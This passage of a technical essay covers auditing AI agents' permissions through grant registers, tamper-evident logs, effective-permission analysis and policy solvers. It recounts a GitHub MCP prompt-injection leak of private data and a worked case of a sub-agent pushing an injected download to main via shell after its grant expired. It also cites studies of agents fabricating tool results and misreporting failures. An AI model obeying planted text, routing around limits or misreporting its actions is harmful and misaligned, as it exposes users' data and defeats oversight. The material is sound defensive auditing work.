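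Even without those details, a public list of permissions would help attackers choose their targets by showing which agents can spend the most and are therefore most worth deceiving. Bell and Parchomovsky describe a related problem they call the information–asset paradox. Good information about ownership can deter theft, but it can also lead thieves to disguise or destroy what they steal, or to take over the registered owner's identity, which for an agent would mean stealing its key.

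The registry could reveal less by returning only whether a particular order is within the agent's limits. Card payments work this way, since a shop learns that the bank has approved a payment but not how much more the customer could spend. Attackers could still try different amounts until they found the limit, so the registry would have to restrict repeated queries. Restricted queries would be safer than publishing the full list, but outsiders would be less able to examine an agent's permissions as a whole.

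The comparison is weakest on compensation. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (Lord Justice Patten, 2015), the Court of Appeal ruled that a lender could claim an indemnity after its registered mortgage turned out to be a forgery. No registrar offers a similar indemnity for agents' permissions. Under the A-corp proposal, a victim could sue the A-corp and sometimes its owners, but the owners would normally risk only what they had invested. An AI manager that gave broad permissions to the wrong agent would have no legal remedy.

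The curtain principle, which lets a land buyer rely on the current entry without looking behind it, is hard to justify without insurance. Buyers can do this partly because the state pays for certain mistakes. An auditor of agents has no such compensation and needs to check the decision and the credential behind each entry, even when a gateway reads the register.

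## Logging what the agent does

The grant register shows what Dana allowed the coding assistant to do. The audit log records what the assistant did and the checks its actions went through. The log has to be stored where the assistant cannot alter it. It is good enough for auditing permissions if someone can trace a change in repository A back to the grant that allowed it.

### What an entry must hold

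At 10:12, during the build repair, the assistant's sub-agent pushes a correction. The log entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | T-88, repair the build in issue 212 | Judge whether the push served the grant's purpose |
| Requester | Dana | Connect the push to a person |
| Agent | Coding assistant 7, configuration 12 | Find the right register entry |
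| Passed to | Sub-agent 7a, which made the call | Follow the delegation |
| Tool | Push a commit | Compare the operation with the grant |
| Arguments | Repository A, branch "fix/212", commit e07b | Check the limit on branches |
| Credential | Token 9c41 | Match GitHub's record of the push |
| Policy version | Team policy 5 | Apply the rules in force at 10:12 |
| Decision | Allowed under grant G-31 | Tell whether anything checked the call |
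| Approver | Dana, at 10:00 | See who accepted the risk |
| Result | GitHub accepted the push | Tell an attempt from a change |

Each entry also needs a time and a correlation identifier, a label that every system handling the request records.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that a log covers from actions an auditor can recover. A log that records a database call without the query or the returned data covers the call, but nobody can reconstruct what happened from it. The paper also shows that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

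Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) give a shorter list in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the IETF, which develops internet standards. It requires logs to record the agent's identity, the user or system it acts for, the resource or tool, the requested action and decision, the time and correlation identifier, any risk assessment behind the decision, and revocations. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the list omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. The entry "push, repository A, allowed" would satisfy the draft, but an auditor could not tell whether the sub-agent pushed to "fix/212" or to the main branch.

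The log should include refused tool calls as well as successful ones. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log shows only the email that went out, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the policy.

The log should also record each permission change, with the old value, the new value and who made it. These changes include edits to the user settings that let commands run without approval. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the entry should identify both agents, the task and the permissions passed on.

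### Why the transcript is not an audit log

The host normally saves a transcript of the model's messages, tool calls and results. Developers use it to find bugs, and it often contains more detail than any other record. But it mixes the agent's actions with what the model wrote about them, and the program being audited writes the whole transcript.

A transcript can describe actions that never happened. In the tests for *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), models sometimes wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The host accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call, so the answer contained a result the model had predicted, not one the tool had returned. Across 13 models, fabricated tool use appeared in 0% to 42.5% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer. Part of the problem came from the host. One model called tools in 61% of its runs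 with this host, but in 93.5% with its own tool-calling interface.

Models can also misreport calls that did take place. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models tool results that contained no usable value. When the tool reported an error, none of the responses were dishonest. When it reported success but returned, for example, an empty or damaged value, up to 45.3% of responses were dishonest, with the model either stating a value the tool had not supplied or making up a reason for declining. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), instructing models to report evidence in a structured format reduced false claims of success after a failed call from 22.8% to 0.8%, though the reports were still the models' own accounts.

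The host can also leave tool calls out of the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, a research coding agent whose host accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, the host rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 left transcripts that lacked calls the model had sent. The rejected calls did not run, but an auditor may need to see such refused attempts.

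Even careful readers can't reliably tell when a transcript has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 transcripts and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 85% of the altered copies but also flagged 42% of the originals. Coding agents may also accept a forged transcript as a true account of their own work.

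### Where to put the log

A tool call passes through several programs, and each can log a different part of it.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's request, approvals, refusals by the host, sub-agent launches | Actions outside the host, and whatever the host fails to write |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, with the grant it checked | Calls by another route, and calls the host has already refused |
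| Tool server | The exact request to the service and the credential used | Other tools, earlier refusals and, unless the host passes it on, the task |
| Resource, such as GitHub | Changes that took effect, whatever route they came by | The task and, with a borrowed token, the agent |

If an organisation can keep only two logs, the host's and the resource's complement each other best, because the host's log records the reason for a call and the resource's log, here GitHub's, records its effect. A gateway's log can replace GitHub's only if no write can bypass the gateway.

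A local tool server is a poor place to keep the only copy of the log, because it may run on the same machine as an agent with shell access. The server should send each entry to separate storage immediately. It can also link the other logs by recording the host's correlation identifier with the commit hash, which identifies the change on GitHub. An IETF draft on audit architecture takes a similar approach, in which every participant keeps its own records and passes the audit context along with the request.

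An audit log can miss an agent's use of a file if the log depends on the agent's behaviour. This happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's work files. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, asking Copilot to summarise a file normally adds an entry to the audit log. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio, noticed that the entry was sometimes missing. He then found that when he asked Copilot not to link to the file, it summarised the file without adding an entry.

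Microsoft rated the fault "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. It told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers, although their logs might be incomplete. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier. The case also appears in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1218* and in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025). Both entries draw on Korman's disclosure and press coverage, so they add little independent confirmation. The OECD entry reports no specific harm.

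Korman's test suggests that the log entry depended on whether Copilot's answer linked to the file, not on whether Copilot read it. By design, the log records such access as a Copilot interaction rather than an ordinary file access by the user, so when that entry was missing, no other entry showed the read. If the file store had separately recorded every read, an auditor could have found the gap.

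### Showing that nobody altered an entry

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a misuse after the fact. Hashes make such edits visible. A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short value that changes if the data change, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same value. In a hash chain, each hash covers one entry and the hash before it:

| Entry in the host's log | Hash |
|---|---|
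| 1. 10:12, push to "fix/212", allowed | *h*₁ = *H*(entry 1) |
| 2. 10:25, push to "fix/212", refused because the grant has expired | *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, entry 2) |
| 3. 10:31, read the comments on issue 212, allowed | *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, entry 3) |
| 4. 10:34, shell command, allowed | *h*₄ = *H*(*h*₃, entry 4) |

If someone changes "refused" to "allowed" in entry 2, *h*₂ no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate those hashes, or delete entry 4 and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. So the auditor needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash held by someone who doesn't control the log.

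To check one old entry against that checkpoint, the auditor has to recalculate every later hash in the chain. A Merkle tree makes this faster by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four entries:

- *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the hashes of entries 1 to 4.
- *p* = *H*(*a*, *b*) and *q* = *H*(*c*, *d*).
- The root is *H*(*p*, *q*), and an outside party keeps a copy of it.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies the entry, *d* and *p*. The auditor calculates *c* from the entry, *q* from *c* and *d*, and the root from *p* and *q*, and then compares the result with the saved root. This is called an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of one million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't need to see any other entry.

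*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a system that combines both methods for agents and can publish the roots on a public ledger. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that, in tests on artificial data, the system detected edited, deleted and reordered log entries.

None of this shows that every action was logged. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to Aider, another coding agent, and made its host write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs the host left out one of the model's replies, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

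Zhao proves in general that a log alone cannot show whether an agent left out an action. If two histories are identical except that the agent takes one extra, unlogged action in the second, both produce the same log, so no check of that log alone can tell them apart. Signatures don't help, because nobody has altered the existing entries.

### Finding missing entries

An auditor can find omissions by comparing the log with one that a different program wrote. The comparison has to run in both directions:

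| Host's log | GitHub's log | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A push | The same push | The action took place as recorded |
| A refused push | Nothing | The host stopped the call |
| Nothing | A push | The host missed it, or someone else used the token |
| A successful push | Nothing | The call failed, or the entry is false |

Dai and colleagues tested this method with a second record, kept outside the host, of all messages between the host and the model, every process started and every file changed. They fixed the comparison rules before collecting the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 altered transcripts and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. It also exposed SWE-agent's missing calls, an omission the researchers had not planted. The second record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the transcripts it checked. As stored, it was 2.78 times their size, because two of the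 hosts rewrote their whole transcript at every step and the researchers kept each version.

The method can miss altered tool results. If a host never sends the last tool result of a run back to the model, the stored messages cannot reveal a change to it. In another experiment, the host changed a failed software test to a pass before the model or the transcript received the result. The stored messages then contained the same false result, but the operating system's exit code, which shows whether a program failed, exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

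The two logs also have to be independent. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) deleted every tool call from 48 records. A simple check for the tools each task required caught 24 of the deletions and missed the other 24 because those tasks did not require any particular tool. A second record, taken as each tool finished, supplied the missing calls, but the same process wrote both records, so one fault could corrupt both.

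Receipts signed by the service that receives a request avoid that dependence. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes such receipts but warns that an owner who requests them from a log cannot tell whether some were withheld. The paper's remedies include sending each receipt to several independent logs, so that a receipt stays hidden only if every log withholds it.

Zhao applies the comparison to approvals in an invented case. A firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent to outsiders in March. The auditor has the agent's log, the log of approved grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

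- For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the approval came three seconds before the agent's entry. This email supports the claim.
- For another, a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the grant log has no approval. If the grant log is complete, this one email disproves the claim.
- The gateway also delivered an email that is missing from the agent's signed log. Because people share the agent's account, the auditor cannot tell who sent it and should leave the question open.

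One clear exception can therefore disprove a claim, while confirming it requires evidence that no email escaped the logs.

### Following content between actions

Even a complete log of tool calls may not explain why an agent made them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose recording every point at which the host moves information. They call these points state transfers and identify eight:

| Transfer | What can go wrong |
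|---|---|
| Reading something outside | A planted instruction enters the context |
| Assembling the context | The host loads an outdated or unsuitable memory |
| Shortening the history | A summary drops the user's restriction |
| Writing to memory | The agent stores an attacker's text for later sessions |
| Merging memories | A claim loses the label showing its source |
| Acting | The agent reuses an approval meant for one action |
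| Restoring an earlier state | The model server keeps text from the cancelled steps |
| Starting a sub-agent | The sub-agent gets more permissions than it should |

At each transfer, the host records where the content came from, what went in and out, which authorisation applied and which checks it ran. It chains the entries with hashes. If Dana writes "use only fix branches" and a later summary leaves out that restriction, the auditor can find the step where it disappeared.

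The researchers tested the idea on 120 normal runs and 120 with planted faults. They found 16.7% of the faults using only a log of tool calls and 98.3% using the full set of transfer records, with no false alarms in either case. Using simple comparisons without model-based checks, they still found 91.7%. Entries averaged 524 bytes, and the median delay for each kind of transfer was under 0.1 milliseconds, excluding model-based checks.

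These results probably overstate what the method would find in practice, because the researchers planted the kinds of faults the records were meant to reveal. They have not tested it on live systems. The design also depends on the host being honest, so it needs a second log to guard against the omissions Dai and colleagues found.

### Privacy and legal duties

A more detailed log is more useful to an auditor but also exposes more if it is stolen. Surapani and colleagues note that a complete log can contain personal data, the whole task and details of tokens. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) adds that even identifiers can let someone connect records about the same person.

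An organisation can reduce this risk by splitting the log. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing sensitive identifiers as keyed hashes, which outsiders cannot reverse by guessing, and keeping full texts in a separate encrypted store. The chain then covers only the hash of each text, so the organisation can delete a text it no longer needs without breaking the chain. As in the register, both stores should hold only a fingerprint of each credential.

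The EU AI Act will soon require some organisations to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. From the same dates, Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers.

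Under the EU AI Act, a coding assistant that repairs builds would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants would. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes, it prescribes no format or specific fields. A provider could therefore comply with a log that doesn't link the agent's actions to the permissions it was granted.

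Six months may also be too short for an audit of permissions. A classic GitHub token can work for years, and someone may discover misuse long after it happened. A better rule is to keep the log entries for a grant until its credentials stop working and the time for investigating them has passed, unless privacy law requires earlier deletion. If an agent stores something in memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the record of where it came from for as long as the memory exists.

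### From a suspicious change to a grant

The day after the build repair, one of Dana's colleagues notices that a script on the main branch of repository A now downloads a program from an unfamiliar address. The team has no gateway, so the auditor starts with GitHub's record of the change and works backwards.

| Record | What the auditor finds | What leads to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's log | At 10:34, Dana's account pushed commit 5d20 to main with token 9c41 | The token's fingerprint |
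| Grant register | The token belongs to grant G-31, which let coding assistant 7 push to "fix/" branches until 10:20 | The agent |
| Host's log, 10:34 | Sub-agent 7a ran a shell command that pushed commit 5d20 | The sub-agent |
| Host's log, 10:08 | The assistant started sub-agent 7a for task T-88 | The task |
| Host's log, 9:58 | Dana asked the assistant to repair the build | The requester |
| Approval of G-31 | Dana approved the grant at 10:00, under a policy that lets maintainers lend write access | None needed |

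Dana's grant did not cover this push, which went to the wrong branch 14 minutes after the grant expired. Before calling the push a violation, the auditor should check that the register is complete for that morning, because Dana might have approved a second grant.

The refusal at 10:25 helps explain how the push got through. The host applied the grant's limits to its push tool, so it stopped the sub-agent's second attempt. It did not apply them to shell commands, which one of Dana's settings allowed without approval, and GitHub accepted the token until 11:00. The log of permission changes shows when she added that setting.

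The transfer records show that at 10:31 the sub-agent read a stranger's new comment on issue 212. The comment contained the address that later appeared in the script. This makes prompt injection likely, though it doesn't prove that the comment caused the push.

The trace would have been much harder if the sub-agent had used the MCP server's classic token. GitHub would still have shown Dana's account, but the token has no register entry, so the auditor would have had to search the server's log for commit 5d20. If the server had not saved the host's correlation identifier, the auditor could have matched the push to a task only by time, and with two agents using the server in the same minute, might not have been able to tell which one made the change.

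## Working out effective permissions from the configuration

The auditor in Dana's case found the push to the main branch because the sub-agent had made it. Unused access leaves no trace in the logs. It is visible only in the configuration, meaning the credentials, roles, policies and settings that determine which calls will succeed. An auditor can review these before the agent acts.

### The procedure

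The calculation has five steps:

1. List every credential within the agent's reach. These include the tokens its owner gave it and any others that its tools can read or use, such as keys stored in files or environment settings.
2. Expand roles and groups. For each credential, find the account behind it and add what every role and group of that account allows, including groups nested inside other groups.
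3. Apply denials and boundaries. A boundary is an upper limit on what an account can do, whatever its roles allow.
4. Add what the tool servers hold. A server may use a credential that the agent never sees.
5. Follow every path by which the agent could gain more access or get another party to act for it.

For a single credential, the first three steps give (*R* ∩ *S* ∩ *B*) − *D*, where *R* is what the account's roles and groups allow, *S* is the credential's scope, *B* is the boundary and *D* is the set of denials. The auditor calculates this for each credential, including those on tool servers, and then combines the results.

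An auditor has to subtract denials from each credential's permissions before combining them. Suppose the team denies Dana's account access to a repository that a shared service token can still open. The agent can open the repository with the token, but an auditor who combined the permissions first and then subtracted the denial would wrongly leave the repository off the list.

If the last step turns up a new credential, the auditor repeats the earlier steps for it. The calculation is finished when a full round adds nothing new.

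Following paths requires two graphs, which Surapani and colleagues keep separate. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where content comes from and where it can go. A stranger who writes an issue has no authority over repository A and does not appear in the first graph, but the second shows the stranger's text reaching an agent that can write to A.

Parkinson and colleagues consider reliable accounting of this kind an open research question, partly because tool servers keep tokens of their own.

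### The coding assistant's total

Suppose that at 10:12, while the assistant is working on the build repair, Dana's machine also stores a key for the team's build logs on AWS, and the build system holds a password for the team's web server.

| Step | What the auditor finds | What the assistant can do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Token 9c41, and a shell that can read the AWS key | Use both, through any program the shell can run |
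| Roles and groups | Dana maintains A, contributes to D and owns 48 private repositories | Up to everything Dana can do, if the credential's scope allows it |
| Denials and boundaries | Token 9c41 covers only repository A | Push to any branch of A until 11:00 |
| Tool servers | The MCP server's classic token, which does not expire | Read and write in Dana's other repositories |
| Paths | The build system runs scripts from A while holding the web server's password | Change the website by changing a script |

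The assistant can't read the web server's password, but it can edit a script that the build system will run with access to that password. Like Hardy's compiler, the build system then uses its own authority to carry out someone else's instructions.

GitHub's broad "repo" scope also lets a program with the classic token manage collaborators, so the program could invite another account into any of Dana's private repositories. That account would keep its access after Dana revoked the token.

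Sixteen of the assistant's about 40 tools can write, so 800 of its 2,000 tool-repository pairs can change something. The original task, summarising the issues of one repository, needs two pairs, or 0.1% of the total.

The count pairs every tool with every repository, but some tools search across many repositories at once or do not involve one at all. Dana only contributes to D, so GitHub would refuse some writes there. If it refused all 16 kinds, 784 writing pairs would remain. The count also leaves out everything the shell can do with the classic token, including operations for which the MCP server has no tool, and anything a tool does beyond its declared behavior.

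### The GitHub case of May 2025

The private repositories matter even when the user asks only about a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) first described the attack that Parkinson and colleagues recount. Two researchers at the security company set up a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones, then posted an issue in the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it.

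A user of the account asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, which led it to access the private repositories and open a pull request on the public one. The pull request, which anyone could read, contained the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

The GitHub MCP attack did not require a flaw in the software. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server works through the user's account. According to Invariant Labs, GitHub cannot fix this by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

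The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own repositories and do not report how often it worked. They recommend their company's scanner and filtering software. But the permissions that made the attack possible were visible beforehand. Strangers could write issues that the agent would read, and the agent's credential could both read private repositories and write where strangers would see the result. The configuration could not show whether the model would follow the planted text.

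Invariant Labs suggests a rule that compares successive tool calls and raises a violation if they name different repositories. This rule would have stopped the attack and still allowed the issue summary. It would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories. It covers only the tools listed in it, so an agent with a shell could get around it. For this task, a token limited to the public repository is stronger protection.

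### What an algorithm can decide

An auditor can follow paths by hand for one assistant, but needs a program for a large organisation. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied what such a program can and cannot do.

In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems*, defined the "safety" problem as the problem of deciding whether a given subject can ever acquire a given right to a given object, starting from the system's current state. Their model starts from an access matrix like Lampson's and adds commands that change it. If particular cells contain the rights a command requires, the command can add or remove rights, or create and destroy subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a repository give any agent the right to read it.

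"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that uses commands to change an access matrix, whether a given right can ever appear. The proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and the rights record the symbols, the machine's position and its state. Commands change the rights as the machine would change its tape, and they create a new subject when the machine needs another square. One right appears only if the machine stops, so an algorithm that could always determine whether a right can appear could also determine whether any Turing machine stops. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do that for every machine.

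The result doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system or a restricted class of systems. The problem stays undecidable even if nobody can ever remove anything, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. It becomes decidable if each command makes only one change. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects an error in the original proof about how hard the one-change case is.

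A more useful restriction also dates from 1976. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Their model, known as take-grant, represents permissions as a graph and allows rights to spread in two ways:

- If X has the "take" right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has.
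- If X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.

Parties can also create new nodes and give up rights they hold. Suppose the assistant's shell can read the MCP server's environment settings, where the classic token is stored. The assistant then effectively has a "take" right over the server. Because the server can write to a private repository, the assistant can acquire that write access. If the assistant also has a "grant" right over its sub-agent, it can pass the access on, although no setting gives the sub-agent that access directly.

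The standard take-grant analysis assumes that everyone along a chain cooperates. This is pessimistic for people but more reasonable for agents, because planted text may lead any agent to cooperate with an attacker.

Real services have rules that do not fit take-grant exactly, but an auditor can still get an answer by overestimating the agent's access. One way is to treat every sub-agent as identical to its parent, treat new files like the existing ones in the same place, and ignore the removal of rights. If an agent can lift a denial, the auditor treats the denial as absent. The number of possible permissions is then finite, and each round of the calculation can only add permissions, so the calculation must end. The result will include some access that the agent could never get, but it will not omit any that the modelled rules allow.

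### Comparing policies with a solver

A single policy can also be hard to read correctly, because it may combine wildcards, conditions and denials. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al.) describes Zelkova, a tool AWS built for this problem. Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true and can often prove that there are none.

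The assistant's AWS key makes a small example. The grant register lets the assistant read build logs, and somebody has written a policy for the key:

| Source | Rule, in simplified notation |
|---|---|
| Register | Allow "GetObject" on names that begin with "logs/build/" |
| Policy | Allow every action that begins with "Get" on names that begin with "logs/" |
| Policy | Deny every action on names that begin with "logs/private/" |

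Let *N*(*a*, *n*) be true when the register allows action *a* on name *n*, and *P*(*a*, *n*) be true when the policy allows it. The auditor runs two queries in the solver.

The first is whether there is unrecorded access, meaning any request that satisfies *P* but not *N*. For example, the solver might return "GetObject" on "logs/deploy/1", which the policy allows but the register does not.

The second question is whether any request satisfies *N* but not *P*. None does, because a name that begins with "logs/build/" also begins with "logs/" and cannot begin with "logs/private/". The policy therefore blocks nothing that the register allows.

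Together, the questions cover both directions of the permission gap for this key. If the owner narrows the policy to match the register, neither question has a solution. That proves the policy and the register are equivalent for every possible name, including files nobody has created yet, which testing thousands of names could not establish.

The proof can require a lot of computation. Backes and colleagues classify the problem as PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every policy. A 2022 talk, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, presented a simplified version of Zelkova and argued that its formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for AWS policies. That may be right for a policy as short as this one, which a careful reader can check by eye. A solver is easier to justify when hundreds of policies change every week.

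AWS customers can run this kind of analysis with IAM Access Analyzer, which has one check for whether a policy makes a resource public and another for whether it allows access the customer wants to rule out. AWS also offers Cedar, an open-source policy language for other applications. An application sends each access request to Cedar's engine for a decision. Cedar has no loops, which makes its policies easier to translate into formulas. If Dana's team wrote its gateway's rules in Cedar, a solver could compare the old and new versions before a change took effect. Progent, which asks for approval before it expands an agent's policy, uses an SMT solver to detect the expansions.

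A solver checks only the policies it is given. Even if it proved that the AWS key gives access only to build logs, the assistant would still have the MCP server's GitHub token.

### Limits that no program enforces

The analysis also assumes that some program applies the policy to each call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) tested this assumption in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* by reading the public source code of three toolkits for building agents. Shah and Kathrotia cite the audit as evidence that the defaults of such toolkits lag behind the controls researchers have designed.

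The audit found that, by default, all three toolkits control which tools a model can call, but none controls what values the model can put in a call.

| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the arguments have the right form | Whether the agent may use those values |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | Whether the agent may use those values |
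| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the action is on a fixed list and within the payment key's scope | Details such as the amount, customer and redirect address |

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a tool that changes a shop's payout account and connected it to a mock shop. A prepared model output then included a request to replace the shop's account with an attacker's. Because the request had the right form, LangChain carried it out through its normal procedure.

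Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a checking program built for the study. ScopeGate refused it because the attacker's account was not on the shop's list of verified accounts. The program also limits amounts of money and refuses calls to any tool the policy does not mention. The lists and limits must come from a source that no model can influence. Otherwise, an instruction that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule for checking it.

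ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to evade it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal. An earlier version let one case through because the refund amount was "NaN", the value computers use for "not a number". That version checked whether the amount was above a ceiling, but a comparison with NaN always comes out false, so the amount did not count as too high.

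These tests come from ScopeGate's own developer, and they cover one attacking model and a short list of tricks. The finding about defaults is better supported, because anyone can check it by reading the code. But it does not show that every application built on these toolkits is unsafe, because developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval. Mellafe Zuvic also did not examine what Stripe's remote server might check.

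An auditor should therefore count a limit on arguments only after finding the program that enforces it on every route to the action. The limit to "fix/" branches in Dana's grant doesn't count, because shell commands bypass it. A refund agent whose $100 limit appears only in its instructions has effective permission to refund whatever the payment key allows.

### Approval power and agents in combination

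Calculating one agent's effective permissions can still miss access that depends on another agent. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time overlooks agents that can approve access for others, and groups of agents that can together reach resources none of them could reach alone.

Suppose Dana's team adds a review agent that can read and approve pull requests for repository A but cannot write code. The coding assistant can open pull requests but, under new rules, can no longer push to the main branch. Together, the two agents can put any code on that branch without human involvement, even though the review agent's own permissions look modest. The review agent also reads descriptions that the assistant writes, so the assistant can influence the decision about its own work.

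Parisel proposes a way to screen for such pairs. It builds a graph with an arrow from agent U to agent V if both of these conditions hold:

- U can write to something that V reads, or the two can communicate directly.
- The permissions involved are far enough apart in the organisation.

The distance between two resources is *F* / 2^(2*D* + 1). *D* is the depth, in a chart of the organisation, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* ranges from 1 to 2 depending on their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, a sensitive finance resource and one in engineering are 1.75/8, or about 0.219, apart. Resources in two different finance teams are 1.75/32, or about 0.055, apart. The security team chooses the distance threshold for an arrow, which is about 0.219 in this example.

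The screen then flags two agents if one can approve the other's access and a path of arrows connects them in either direction. If the path runs from the approver to the other agent, the approver can grant access and also influence how the other agent uses it. If the path runs the other way, the requesting agent can influence the approval decision. The screen also flags connected agents that together can reach areas the organisation wants to keep apart.

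Parisel applies this to an invented company in which one agent writes evidence to a queue and a second reads it and decides whether to release data to the first. Each agent stays within the company's limit for a single agent, but the screen flags the pair because the first can influence the second.

The screen catches the manipulation in this example only because the approving agent can also read a deployment policy in engineering. Without that unrelated permission, the distance between the two agents would fall to about 0.055 and the arrow between them would disappear. An auditor should therefore list every approval relationship separately, whatever the distance.

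Two agents can also combine their reach when neither approves anything. One agent might read private code and write to the team's shared notes, while another reads the notes and comments on public issues. Together they can publish the code, which neither could do alone. Both agents would pass a check of each session against the Rule of Two unless somebody had labelled the notes as sensitive. Parisel's method would list the second agent's actions as part of the first agent's reach if the distance between their permissions meets the threshold.

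The calculation is manageable. Comparing *n* agents with *m* actions each takes at most *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² comparisons, which is just under 25 million for 100 agents with 50 actions each. Collecting the inputs is harder, because somebody has to record which resources each approval gives access to and which agents share files or channels. If every agent reads from and writes to the same chat channel, every pair meets the first condition for an arrow, and the graph may connect most of the organisation.

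Parisel has demonstrated the method only on the invented company, and describes a flagged pair as a reason for review, not proof that an attack would work. The distance measure also ignores what an agent does to a resource, so reading a file and deleting it have a distance of zero. The pairs in which one agent approves another's access are a sensible place to start, since there are usually few of them and auditors can consider whether a person should make each decision instead.

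## Testing what tools and agents can do in practice

An auditor has to attempt forbidden actions and see whether anything stops them, because calculating permissions from the configuration can miss faults. A tool may be able to do more than its description says. For example, a tool for searching notes may be able to open any file on the user's machine. A rule may also fail to cover every route to the action it forbids, which is how a shell command got around the branch limit in Dana's grant.

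### A precedent from phones

Android apps have long had to declare the permissions they want, such as permission to read the user's contacts. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compared the permissions apps declared with those they needed. The researchers' tool, Stowaway, found the calls a compiled app makes to Android's programming interface and looked up the permission each call requires. A permission was excess if the app declared it but none of its calls required it.

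The researchers built the lookup table by running automated tests on Android itself. They then used Stowaway to check 940 apps and found that about a third requested more permissions than they needed. Many developers seemed to be trying to follow least privilege, but Android's documentation lacked enough information about which permissions their calls required.

Stowaway only had to look for apps that requested more permissions than they used, because Android itself refuses a protected call from an app that lacks the permission. Nothing similar holds an MCP tool to its description. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, point out that a user may approve one narrow tool call, but a local MCP server typically runs with the same file access as the user. An auditor of agents therefore also has to look for tools that do more than they declare.

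### Expected refusals

The auditor lists the actions that the agent's tier or register entry should allow. For each one, the auditor adds the most similar forbidden actions: a stronger operation on the same resource, the same operation on another resource, and the same action through a different tool, from a sub-agent or after the grant expires. The auditor then attempts every action on the list in a test copy, which has the same software and settings but holds dummy repositories and passwords that give no access.

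For Dana's grant, which covers pushes to "fix/" branches in repository A until 10:20, the results could look like this:

| Attempt on the test copy | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push to a "fix/" branch with the push tool | Allowed | Allowed |
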